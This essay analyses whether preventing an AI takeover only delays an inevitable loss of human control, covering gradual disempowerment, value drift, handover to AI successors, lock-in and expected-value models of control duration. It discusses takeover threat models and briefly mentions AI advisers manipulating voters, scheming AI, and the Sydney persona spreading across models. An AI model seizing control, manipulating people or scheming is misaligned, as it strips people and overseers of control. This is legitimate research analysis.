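*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any sudden leap in AI or any plot by AI systems. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. That need limited how badly they could treat people, and AI could remove it by doing the work and the thinking instead.

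The economy would probably change first. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People earn money because they are useful and spend it on what they want, so the economy produces what they want. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't. People who expect this will stop training for jobs that may vanish, which will speed up the change.

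Most people might remain comfortable, living on dividends or a state income, while the economy increasingly served purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this economic route, from widespread AI use through job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs.

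Culture has depended on humans too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Once AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread because those systems readily repeat it, even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to adopt the same character.

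States have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to care what its citizens want. AI could also give it unprecedented influence over what they think.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence both voters and governments, making it harder for voters to tax the companies and share out the money. Losing economic power makes it harder for people to keep political power, and vice versa. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

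In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes things worse. People have often resisted the changes new technology brought, sometimes violently. He expects some people to rebel against AI systems that limit their freedom and others to become attached to those systems and defend them, which could lead to open political conflict. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. The mere expectation of advanced AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

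Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide loss of human control. His objections are weaker against the claim that humans will lose control eventually, because a backlash can fail, or can succeed in one country while another automates and overtakes it. But for disempowerment to be nearly certain, resistance would have to fail everywhere that mattered, and no group of humans could make its remaining power last, for example through a constitution that loyal AI systems enforce.

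Competition drives most of gradual disempowerment, so Assadi's three conditions could interrupt it too. Gradual disempowerment is therefore not an independent reason to expect the loss of control, and adding its probability to that of an evolutionary future would count many of the same futures twice.

### Values that change over generations

Humans might keep governing but stop wanting what people want today. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Values might keep changing like this even if people stopped dying, as Hanson's examples of firms, cities and nations suggest.

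Small changes in values could add up. If each generation lost a random 1% of the original values it inherited, and nobody ever recovered them, about 37% would be left after a hundred generations and almost none after a thousand. Selection could also push values in a particular direction. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. He thinks that if technology and society somehow stood still, people would probably evolve either a direct desire for many descendants or a strong dislike of contraception.

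Whether this is a loss of control depends on who has to endorse the goals that guide civilisation. Control can survive any amount of change if the people alive at the time are the ones who must endorse them, but if the goals have to be ones that people today would endorse, control will almost certainly end unless something stops or reverses the drift.

Several things might stop value change from ending human control. Assadi thinks moral questions may have right answers that people will eventually find, in which case values would converge instead of drifting. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he also thinks AGI systems might hold a civilisation's values fixed. Bostrom suggests a less rigid safeguard for uploads that want to alter themselves. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to supervise the change and undo it if the original would not have approved. Value change would be almost certain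 to end human control only if such methods failed or people kept choosing not to use them.

### A new risk with each generation of AI

Preventing a takeover by one AI system doesn't prevent a takeover by a later one. Developers who have aligned one generation of AI may still fail with a later generation that works differently or is much more capable. If the risk is the same in every generation, or in every century, human control will almost certainly end eventually.

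The outcome is very different if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance that no takeover ever happens is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 81%. If the risk instead falls more slowly, so that the tenth generation carries a tenth of the first one's risk and the hundredth a hundredth, takeover is certain eventually, but it could take extremely long. Starting from the same 10%, humans would still have about a 24% chance of being in control after a million generations.

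So for the delay view to hold, the risks from successive generations of AI must add up to infinity; it isn't enough that each generation carries some risk. If control is to end soon, the risks must also fall slowly or not at all. The risks might well fall, since trusted AI systems could help test new ones and developers would learn from experience. A strong enough government could also forbid new designs, and at technological maturity there would be no important new designs to try. But more capable systems might be harder to test and do more damage if the tests missed something, and developers in a race might not wait for the results.

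### Giving up control willingly

People might also hand over control willingly. Bostrom's uploads choose to hire executive modules because the modules manage their affairs better than they can. Jedlička expects some people to grow so close to AI systems that they campaign for them, and he cites a study in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. A society that had trusted AI advisers for generations might vote, perhaps rightly, to let them govern.

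If a handover of control to AI can't be undone, even a small chance of one each century makes one likely eventually. But it is nearly certain only if everyone able to keep control either gives it up or becomes too weak to prevent a handover, and no earlier generation has made a handover impossible. Some people would surely refuse to give up control. Jedlička thinks AI could provoke widespread "reactance", psychologists' term for the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat.

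A willing handover may also differ from the loss of control that AI safety work aims to prevent. If people chose their successors carefully and gave them goals they endorsed, humans would still be in control in the widest sense. If AI advisers had manipulated the voters, the handover would be much closer to a slow takeover. Machines would govern in both cases, but their goals might be very different.

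### The end of control and the same end state

Even if these arguments convince someone that human control has a 99% chance of ending within a few centuries, Denkenberger's reply to Barnett still applies, because a 1% chance of control for a billion years gives an expected ten million years of control. He would make the same reply at 99.9999999%. The expected gain would then be only one year, so the stakes would remain astronomical only if humans controlled far more than Earth during that billion years.

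Even if humans were certain to lose control eventually, it wouldn't follow that prevention achieves only a delay. Every king dies, but who inherits the throne can matter for centuries. The delay view also requires that the world end up in the same state as if the takeover had happened, or at least have the same chances of each possible state. Vasco Grilo came closer to this claim in a comment on Barnett's post, saying that an early takeover might make a difference for a while, but that the difference might become negligible in the long run.

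Competition is the best argument for that stronger claim. If selection is strong enough, it might produce the same ruthlessly efficient agents whether humans lost control in 2040 or 2540, much as farming spread over most of the world regardless of what hunter-gatherers wanted. But Shulman's reply applies here too. If patient agents can compete almost as well as agents that value only expansion, the future depends heavily on the early settlers' goals, and the people in charge when settlement begins may decide what those goals are.

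The other causes give it less support. Random changes in human values would be very unlikely to produce the goals of an AI that might have seized power in 2040. Successors that people chose deliberately would probably differ from an AI that took power by force. Gradual disempowerment might leave different systems in charge depending on the laws, owners and cultures that shaped them. A takeover in 2540 would have the same range of outcomes as one in 2040 only if people had learned nothing useful from five centuries of experience with AI about what goals to give it.

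Even a small difference in those outcomes would matter. Suppose the extra five hundred years made it one percentage point more likely that whoever eventually took over would run a civilisation as good as the human one. Over the following billion years, this would be worth as much as ten million years of human control, or twenty thousand times the length of the delay.

Barnett could answer that he doesn't have to prove the end states will be identical. If nobody can tell whether five more centuries of human control would make the eventual outcome better or worse, the possible gains and losses cancel out in expectation, and only the delay is left to count. This is probably the strongest form of his argument, but it depends on how little anyone can predict about the far future, and it would work even if humans weren't bound to lose control.

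## The case that temporary control can still have permanent effects

The people who wrote the US Constitution have been dead for about two centuries, but some of their values still shape how Americans live. In his essay on path-dependence for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill suggests those values could last far longer. If the United States builds superintelligence first and then sets up AI-enforced institutions based on liberal principles, a few men who held power for a few decades will have influenced the very long-term future in a way they would have liked.

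On this view, humans can affect what happens over billions of years without staying in power that long, as long as they influence which values and successors prevail. MacAskill considers the persistence of values, including values that provide for their own revision, much more important than the persistence of any person or regime. For example, a civilisation that settles moral questions by open debate might eventually drop every opinion its founders held but keep the practice of debate they established.

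### Lasting effects without a lasting state

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in in a way that fits this view. It requires only that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, not that any particular state of the world lasts. For example, independent groups might send colonists into space in so many directions that nobody could ever coordinate them again. The colonies might change constantly, but they could no longer be united under a single government.

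The outcome of a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world could affect how good the future is, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. Constant change in the past is therefore weak evidence that nothing will ever settle.

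Finnveden gave a simpler definition in a 2023 interview, according to *what is lock in*. He said that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. By this definition, human control is not locked in if humans are bound to lose it after a thousand years. But how they lose it could still lock in almost everything that follows, in the sense used in Finnveden and colleagues' paper.

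### A thousand years of human control

Suppose that in case A, misaligned AI systems take over in 2035. In case B, people prevent this, keep control for a thousand years, think about what they want, and in 3035 hand over to successors they have chosen. The gain from prevention then has two parts:

**gain = Δp × (v₁ × 1,000 + v₂ × L₂)**

Here v₁ is how much better each year of human control is than the same year would be under the AI systems of case A. Similarly, v₂ is how much better each year after the handover is under the chosen successors than it would be under those AI systems, and L₂ is the number of years that difference lasts.

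Suppose again that a research programme cuts the probability of takeover by one in a thousand, and that a year of human control is better than a year of AI control by the equivalent of a million lives. The programme's effect on the thousand years of human control is then worth a million lives in expectation. If the chosen successors are better by only ten thousand lives a year, but stay better for a billion years, their advantage adds ten billion lives in expectation. Even an advantage of one life a year would add a million, as much as the thousand years of human control.

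The result changes if case B instead ends with AI systems much like those of 2035 taking over by force in 3035. Preventing takeover in 2035 would then have gained only a thousand years of human control. This is true even if the two sets of AI systems have different goals. One might fill the galaxy with paperclips and the other with staples, but the two futures would be equally worthless. MacAskill requires a lasting influence to meet three conditions: events could easily have gone the other way, the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change the expected value of the future. The choice between paperclips and staples could meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third.

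Delaying an AI takeover by a thousand years could have a lasting benefit if research during that time gave better goals to the AI systems that eventually took over. This could be true even if nobody planned the takeover or chose those systems as successors.

Competition could also eventually make both cases end the same way. If this took 100,000 years, and the successors in case B were better by ten lives a year until then, the gain after control ended would be another million lives. Prevention would then be worth two million lives, which is twice the value of the thousand years of control alone but far less than ten billion.

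Moral reflection might have the same effect as competition if it leads everyone to similar conclusions. If the AI systems in case A were willing to reflect, they might reach the same conclusions as the chosen successors.

| How case B continues after 3035 | Does the difference from case A survive? |
|---|---|
| Humans hand over to successors with better, stable values | Yes, possibly for billions of years |
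| AI systems like those of 2035 take over | No, prevention gains only the thousand years |
| AI systems with better goals take over without permission | Yes, if those goals last |
| Competition or moral reflection leads A and B to the same end | Only until they reach it |
| Humans choose successors worse than the AI systems of case A | Yes, but prevention has done lasting harm |

### The long reflection

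The best-known proposal for using such a period is Toby Ord's "Long Reflection", from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord wants humanity to first achieve existential security by making the risk of permanent catastrophe very low. People could then take their time working out what future they want before trying to bring it about.

*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, defends the idea by imagining that earlier generations had settled space without it. They might have taken slavery to other stars a few hundred years ago, or segregation sixty years ago, and people today might take factory farming. Adelstein points out that Ord never meant it as an exact plan, and that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while everyone reflected. He also expects AI to shorten the process, perhaps doing more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

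Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that spending a thousand years on reflection before using the stars would lose only one millionth of the value of a billion-year future. The greater danger is a permanent disaster during those thousand years. If the risk were 1% per century, humanity would have about a 10% chance of not surviving the period, and reflection would have to make the future about 11% better to make up for that risk. This is why existential security has to come first in Ord's plan. Preventing one takeover is therefore not enough to start a long reflection if other takeovers remain likely.

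In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim he calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards nearly the best possible outcomes. He suggests that such a society would face very little existential risk, leave room for many moral views and keep many futures open.

### Choosing when to hand over

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led a safety team at OpenAI, wants to separate the arrival of extremely capable AI from the decision about who should take over control from us (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, 2023). Companies might build such AI within a few years, but he thinks people would naturally want several generations to decide on a successor. He therefore thinks developers should build only systems that people can use without having made that decision.

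Christiano doubted that he would be happy to replace humans with machines even in a hundred years. He understands, at least roughly, how people argue, raise children and try to make each generation a little wiser than the last, and he would rather improve that process for a long time than jump to a radically different world. He also said he would be unhappy if an AI company, including Anthropic, made that decision alone, even though he then belonged to the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board.

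The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed the same subject on a podcast about "worthy successors" (The Trajectory, *Joe Carlsmith*). The episode's title describes the successor as a wiser civilisation powered by AI. Such a successor could still include humans, so it might be hard to say when the change happened.

Part of the difficulty is that handing over trust differs from handing over decisions, a distinction Daniel Kokotajlo draws in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People have handed over trust if AI systems could betray them and they are relying on the systems not to. They have handed over decisions if the systems act without anyone really directing them. An AI adviser that could seize power but only gives advice has been given trust but not decisions. A closely guarded system that runs a port by itself makes decisions but needs much less trust. In case B, people might formally hand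 over in 3035 after centuries in which their AI systems could have taken control at any time.

Some proposals hand over to AI systems only what is needed to get through the dangerous period. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes AI systems that deal with the risks from other powerful AI while humans keep the long-term decisions, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with space. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* goes further by assuming that people hand over both trust and decisions, but the AI systems' aims are still modest. They would end the immediate danger, prevent coups and protect human deliberation, while staying at roughly human levels of intelligence. They would need to understand human values well enough for these tasks, but not well enough to fill the universe without consulting humans.

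In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks they could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope when technology is changing quickly. Before giving them this power, he would want strong evidence that they weren't scheming and that they held coherent values but were willing to revise them. He would also want them to have proved themselves in less important work, such as running a company. The handover could happen gradually, if people gave political rights to digital minds and those minds became so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions.

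Adelstein's condition that the systems keep revising their values complicates the successor argument. Successors that change too easily may lose whatever made them worth choosing, while those that never change preserve their makers' mistakes. They would need a stable way of revising their values, and the benefit of choosing them would last only if they ended up with better values than the AI systems of case A would have.

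People also disagree about whether humans should be able to take control back after handing it over, a question Adelstein discussed with Fin Moorhouse on a Forethought podcast. A reversible handover would let people correct a bad choice, but it would also let a later human government dismiss good successors for bad reasons. And as long as people really could take power back, they would not have entirely lost control.

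### Commitments that expire

People might also make lasting mistakes long before any handover by setting up AI-enforced laws that nobody can repeal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He cites a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation.

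MacAskill gives the modern example of the Intelsat project, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which came into force four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill would use the same approach for questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and how to use the resources of space. He suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation rather than a set number of years, because if AI systems think a thousand times faster than people, a twenty-year law would span as much thinking as a person could do in twenty thousand years.

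An expiry date helps only if somebody can still refuse to renew the law. A ruler with a loyal AI army could renew it every twenty years without asking anyone. Some decisions are hard to undo even after the law behind them expires. If a temporary treaty let companies claim star systems that were easy to defend, the companies might keep them after the treaty lapsed. For that reason, MacAskill also wants to delay large-scale settlement of space. He suggests, for instance, that restrictions could take effect once the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's.

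### How people might use the extra time

Even a thousand years would do little good if people spent them badly, and Adelstein doubts that people left in charge would do much moral reflection. People can already ask philosophers how to do the most good with their careers, but hardly anyone does. He expects that if AI advisers gave people an unwelcome answer to a moral question, many wouldn't believe it and others wouldn't care. He guesses that continued human control would probably lead to a future worth less than 1% of the best possible one. This makes him somewhat wary of efforts to prevent a near-term handover, since they might reduce the chance of a good one ever happening.

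MacAskill gives another reason for doubt, which he credits to the economist Philip Trammell. A world that comes close to disaster is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and run. The worlds where safety work prevents a takeover may therefore be among those least likely to use the extra time well.

Adelstein responds to people who doubt that reflection helps at all. If more thought before a big decision wouldn't improve it, less thought probably would, since we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already. That is a good argument for thinking more than we do now, but it doesn't show that a thousand years would be better than fifty. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that people who reason for too long without testing their ideas accumulate mistakes. If an argument has fifty steps and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all are right is about 8%. The reader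 would rather reflect while expanding into space, so that experience could correct the theory. This would work well for experiments that people can stop, but they might not be able to stop a settlement around another star.

People could also use the time to make bad values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that makes its society stable, then reflects for hundreds of years, growing more confident and less likely to change its mind. This may be a long reflection if all of humanity takes part, but a small ruling group could go through the same process. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix today's opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought carefully and would still listen to new arguments.

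Human control might even be worse than its alternative while it lasts. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that people will eventually build AI systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat. He describes a world in which billions of copies of such a system cannot own anything, and people alter them whenever they dislike what the copies do. If that went on for a thousand years, v₁ could be negative.

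A handover in 3035 might not be much better informed than one in 2035. People would have a thousand years' experience of AI, but perhaps very little with the particular systems about to take over. A system that behaved well when running a company might not do so when running a galaxy. Even with more data, AI systems might struggle with a task described in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, which is to work out people's values from their moral judgements and then find some agreement among values that conflict. The paper cites Carlsmith for the view that the first part of this task faces obstacles even with unlimited data and intelligence.

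Choosing successors who are even slightly better on average could still bring an enormous benefit over a billion years, but choosing slightly worse ones could do just as much harm. On this view, the case for prevention therefore depends less on how long people would keep control than on whether they would probably use it to improve what came next.

### How much this century settles

MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, so losing a third of it would reduce the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18%. MacAskill therefore expects this century to have a large influence on the long-run future but to leave most of the uncertainty in place.

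He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction and disempowerment by AI, such as AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space, so extinction and disempowerment together account for less than a sixth of the total variance. He doubts that anyone can consistently claim to know whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one while refusing to form an opinion on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

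Preventing a takeover can be important even if whether one happens accounts for little of the variance in the future's value. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that makes the future worthless, and that if humans keep control, the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Whether a takeover happens accounts for only about 9% of the variance, but preventing it would raise the expected value from 45 to 50. If a takeover were certain unless prevented, it would account for none of the variance, and preventing it would be worth ten times as much.

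MacAskill expects two thirds of the variance to remain in 2100, which also matters for the successor argument. Some of that uncertainty may concern things nobody can influence, but much of it may depend on decisions that people, or whoever has replaced them, will make in later centuries. People who kept control only until 3035 could still make some of those decisions.

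## How the expected value depends on how long control lasts

Much of the disagreement over takeover is about L, the number of years for which a human-controlled future would differ from an AI-controlled one. Nobody can observe L, so philosophers usually calculate from a hazard rate instead. One surprising result is that, in the simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low.

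### The same risk in every century

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The model builds on work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, whom he credits in an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

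**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

The expected value of the future is equal to that of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. The same calculation applies to AI takeover if r is the risk per century that humans permanently lose control and v is how much better a century of human control is than a century of AI control.

Suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

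**(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v**

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk gives humans ten percentage points more chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk gives them one percentage point more chance of a future worth fifty, so both gain half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century, and an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of a century. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more than that.

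In this model, a higher risk gives safety workers more to prevent but leaves less future to save. If the work removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction, a higher risk makes it less valuable. For example, removing a tenth of a percentage point from this century's risk adds half a year to the expected future if the risk is 20% per century, but fifty years if it is 0.2%.

Safety work might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain only five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, would gain 45 centuries. He doubts that anyone could do this today, because it would take institutions that lasted, directly or through successors, for millions of years.

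### When the risk falls by itself

Safety work today doesn't have to reduce later risks if they will fall anyway. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level. Most of the gain from cutting this century's risk is then

**f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V**

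where V is the value of the future once the danger has passed. As before, f × r is the extra chance of getting through this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous ones.

For example, the risk might be 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it with humans in control. Humans then have an 80% chance of keeping control through the next century and reaching a future worth 999 centuries. The gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under constant risk. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the later risk were one in ten million per century, human control would last another billion years on average after the first two centuries, and the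 gain would be 160,000 centuries.

The dangerous period has to be short, though. The value falls from 16 to 2.8 if the period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

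Thorstad considers whether humanity might become safer by growing wiser, growing richer or settling space, and finds none of these arguments strong enough. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises questions too large for his paper. This possibility is close to the case Finnveden and colleagues make for lasting control. Thorstad therefore shows how much depends on a fall in risk, but does not address the main reason to expect one.

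### When AI control can end too

Unlike extinction, which is usually permanent, AI control might end, because the AI systems could hand power back or humans could rebel successfully. In a simple model where control can change in both directions, human control has a chance a of ending each year, and AI control has a chance b of reverting to human control each year.

Suppose a is 1% and b is 2%. If people prevent a takeover, humans are certainly in control at first, and a year later they have a 99% chance of still being in control. If people don't prevent it, the chance that humans are in control starts at zero and rises to 2%. The gap has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 97. After another year it is about 94, because it shrinks by a + b, or 3%, every year. Adding up the gaps gives 1/0.03, so prevention gains about 33 years of human control. In the very long run, humans have a two-thirds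 chance of being in control either way, and the effect of prevention has washed out. In general,

**gain = Δp × v/(a + b)**

If b is zero, the research programme from the earlier examples is worth a million lives when a is one in a thousand per year, and a trillion lives when a is one in a billion per year. The programme and the takeover are the same in both estimates, and only what happens afterwards differs.

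A high b lowers the gain just as much as a high a. If human control would last a billion years but AI control only a thousand, a + b is still about one in a thousand. Preventing a takeover then gains only about a thousand years of human control, because humans would have regained control after roughly that long anyway. The gain is therefore astronomical only if both human control and AI control would last a very long time.

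The right value of *a* also depends on which sense of human control matters. Someone who counts rule by well-chosen successors as human control could expect humans to stop governing within five hundred years and still set *a* at one in a billion.

### A small chance of permanent control

Someone who is unsure whether control would last can give each possibility a probability. Suppose that once humans have avoided a takeover, they have a chance q of keeping control for a billion years and otherwise keep it for a thousand. The expected duration in years is

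**q × 1,000,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000**

If q, the probability that control is permanent, is one in a million, permanent and temporary control each contribute about a thousand years to the expected duration. If q is higher, most of the expected duration comes from permanent control, even if permanent control is still very unlikely.

Denkenberger's reply to Barnett therefore fails if we count only Earth. His one in a billion chance of lasting control is far below the threshold and adds only one year to the expected thousand years.

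The reply works if permanent control comes with the settlement of space. Bostrom's supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, compared with perhaps 10¹⁰ on Earth. A thousand years on Earth would contain 10¹³ years of human life, and a billion years in the supercluster would contain 10³², which is 10¹⁹ times as many. The threshold for q therefore falls from one in a million to about 10⁻¹⁹. If q is Denkenberger's one in a billion, the long possibility contributes ten billion times as much to the expected value as the short one.

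In this version, the 10⁻¹⁹ threshold applies to permanence and settlement together, but a civilisation could have one without the other, as under the restrictive world government that Hanson expects. The comparison also assumes that the value difference per person is the same around other stars as on Earth, although an AI civilisation might have settled the same stars.

But Denkenberger didn't need to pick such an extreme number. Barnett says only that the extra period of control would "presumably" be brief. If there is even a 0.1% chance that he is wrong, the expected duration is about a million years, even if nobody leaves Earth. To keep it near a thousand years, he has to be more than 99.9999% sure that control won't last, and none of the arguments for eventual loss of control comes close to justifying that much confidence. Whether people should act on chances as small as 10⁻¹⁹ is a separate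 question, but many people buy insurance against events with less than a 0.1% chance of happening.

### Tarsney's comparison with health spending

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has published the most detailed models. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), he considers actions that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. He says their value depends on how much better the state is (importance), how much the action raises its probability (tractability), how long the state lasts (persistence), and how long the alternative would have lasted (complement persistence). In the two-state illustration, these are v, Δp, 1/a and 1/b.

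Tarsney combines the last two into one rate, r, of what he calls exogenous nullifying events. After such an event, it no longer matters what the action achieved. His main example is human survival. A war or an engineered disease could later destroy the civilisation that the action saved. If humans had died out instead, another intelligent species could later evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take their place. He thinks r is probably below one in a hundred per year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰.

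He then compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is a health programme in poor countries that gives people a total of 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research that lowers the risk of human extinction, for example from pandemics. He deliberately uses assumptions unfavourable to the research, counting only its benefits more than a thousand years from now and assuming that it achieves very little. He guesses that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys perhaps 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so he credits the research with raising the chance of survival by two trillionths of a percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

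In Tarsney's steady state model, humans stay on Earth, where they live about six billion healthy years each year. The research accounts for 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that, or 0.00012 healthy years a year. At that rate, the research takes 83 million years to match the health programme. The annual rate of nullifying events therefore has to be below about 1.2 in a hundred million, which he considers extremely demanding for a civilisation on one planet. One such event, the evolution of another intelligent species, might happen more often than that.

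But the result depends heavily on how much a million dollars reduces the risk. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Todd (2017) that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or one in ten million per million dollars. At that rate, the research would gain 600 healthy years annually and overtake the health programme after 17 years. A modest delay might then justify the spending, although preventing a takeover gains less per year than preventing extinction if life under AI control is worth something.

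### Why settling space raises the value so steeply

In Tarsney's cubic growth model, humans start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average, so the whole supercluster would hold about 6 × 10²² people, close to Bostrom's figure. With the same tiny effect on the risk, the research now has a higher expected value than the health programme if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about one in 7,400. The difference between the two futures therefore has to last only about 7,400 years on average, instead of 83 million.

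The value rises so quickly because the benefits grow in two ways. The radius of the settled region is proportional to the time elapsed, so its volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows with the cube of time. If r falls to a tenth, the effect of the research lasts ten times as long, and civilisation has a thousand times as many stars on average while it lasts. The value rises ten thousandfold. In symbols,

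**∫₀^∞ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴**

Here t³ represents the growing number of stars, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t. With Tarsney's numbers for the density of stars and the value of each, the research is worth about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴ health programmes when expansion within the galaxy provides most of the benefit. His results show how the two models differ. A value of 1 means that the research and the health programme do equally well.

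| Nullifying events per year | Humans stay on Earth | Humans settle space |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The values in the last column don't follow the fourth power at every rate. At high rates, most of the value comes from Earth, because a nullifying event usually happens before humans have settled many stars. A thousand years of expansion at a tenth of light speed covers a radius of only a hundred light years, which contains about ninety stars at Tarsney's average density. The growth slows again between one in 100,000 and one in a million, because after 1.3 million years the settlers have filled the Milky Way and reached the much emptier space beyond it. At still lower rates, most of the value comes from other galaxies,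 and it follows the fourth power again.

Thorstad also models cubic growth, in which case a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 60.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% and 73,505 if it is 2%. The value varies with roughly 1/r³ instead of 1/r⁴, because a tenth of a small risk is a smaller change in probability than a tenth of a large one. He urges caution about assuming cubic growth, because demographers expect the human population to shrink, and even a spacefaring civilisation would have to be remarkably determined to keep expanding in every direction for so long.

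Even when the research has the higher expected value, that result needn't depend on the extremely distant future. If nullifying events occur at a rate of one per 100,000 years, 99% of the research's value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney thinks people may have reason to care about the next few thousand or million years but much less about the billions after that. The case for preventing takeover would then depend less on permanent control than the usual argument suggests.

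### Applying the model to takeover

Tarsney's target state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. By that standard a takeover might not be a catastrophe, since the AI systems would themselves be an intelligent civilisation. To apply his model to takeover, we have to make human control the target state and have r include every way that human control could end or, after a takeover, be restored. The value per star becomes the difference in value between a star run by humans and the same star run by AI, which could be much smaller than the value of 300 million lives.

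If humans who avoided a takeover would lose control anyway after about a thousand years on average, r is at least one in a thousand. In that case, the first row of the table applies, and the research does far less good than the health programme even if humans settle space. With Todd's more optimistic estimate of what money can do, the same row shows the research doing as much good as about 60 health programmes if humans stay on Earth and 1,700 if they settle space. These figures assume that a takeover would destroy everything of value. If it destroyed only part of that value, they would be proportionally lower.

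Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who wrote a critique of an earlier version of Tarsney's paper, point out that in the model, the effect of the research can start to fade only after a thousand years. They doubt that a sceptic would accept this. Elliott Thornley, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, notes that starting so late has an advantage, because the risk can be constant after that date even if it is much higher over the next few centuries.

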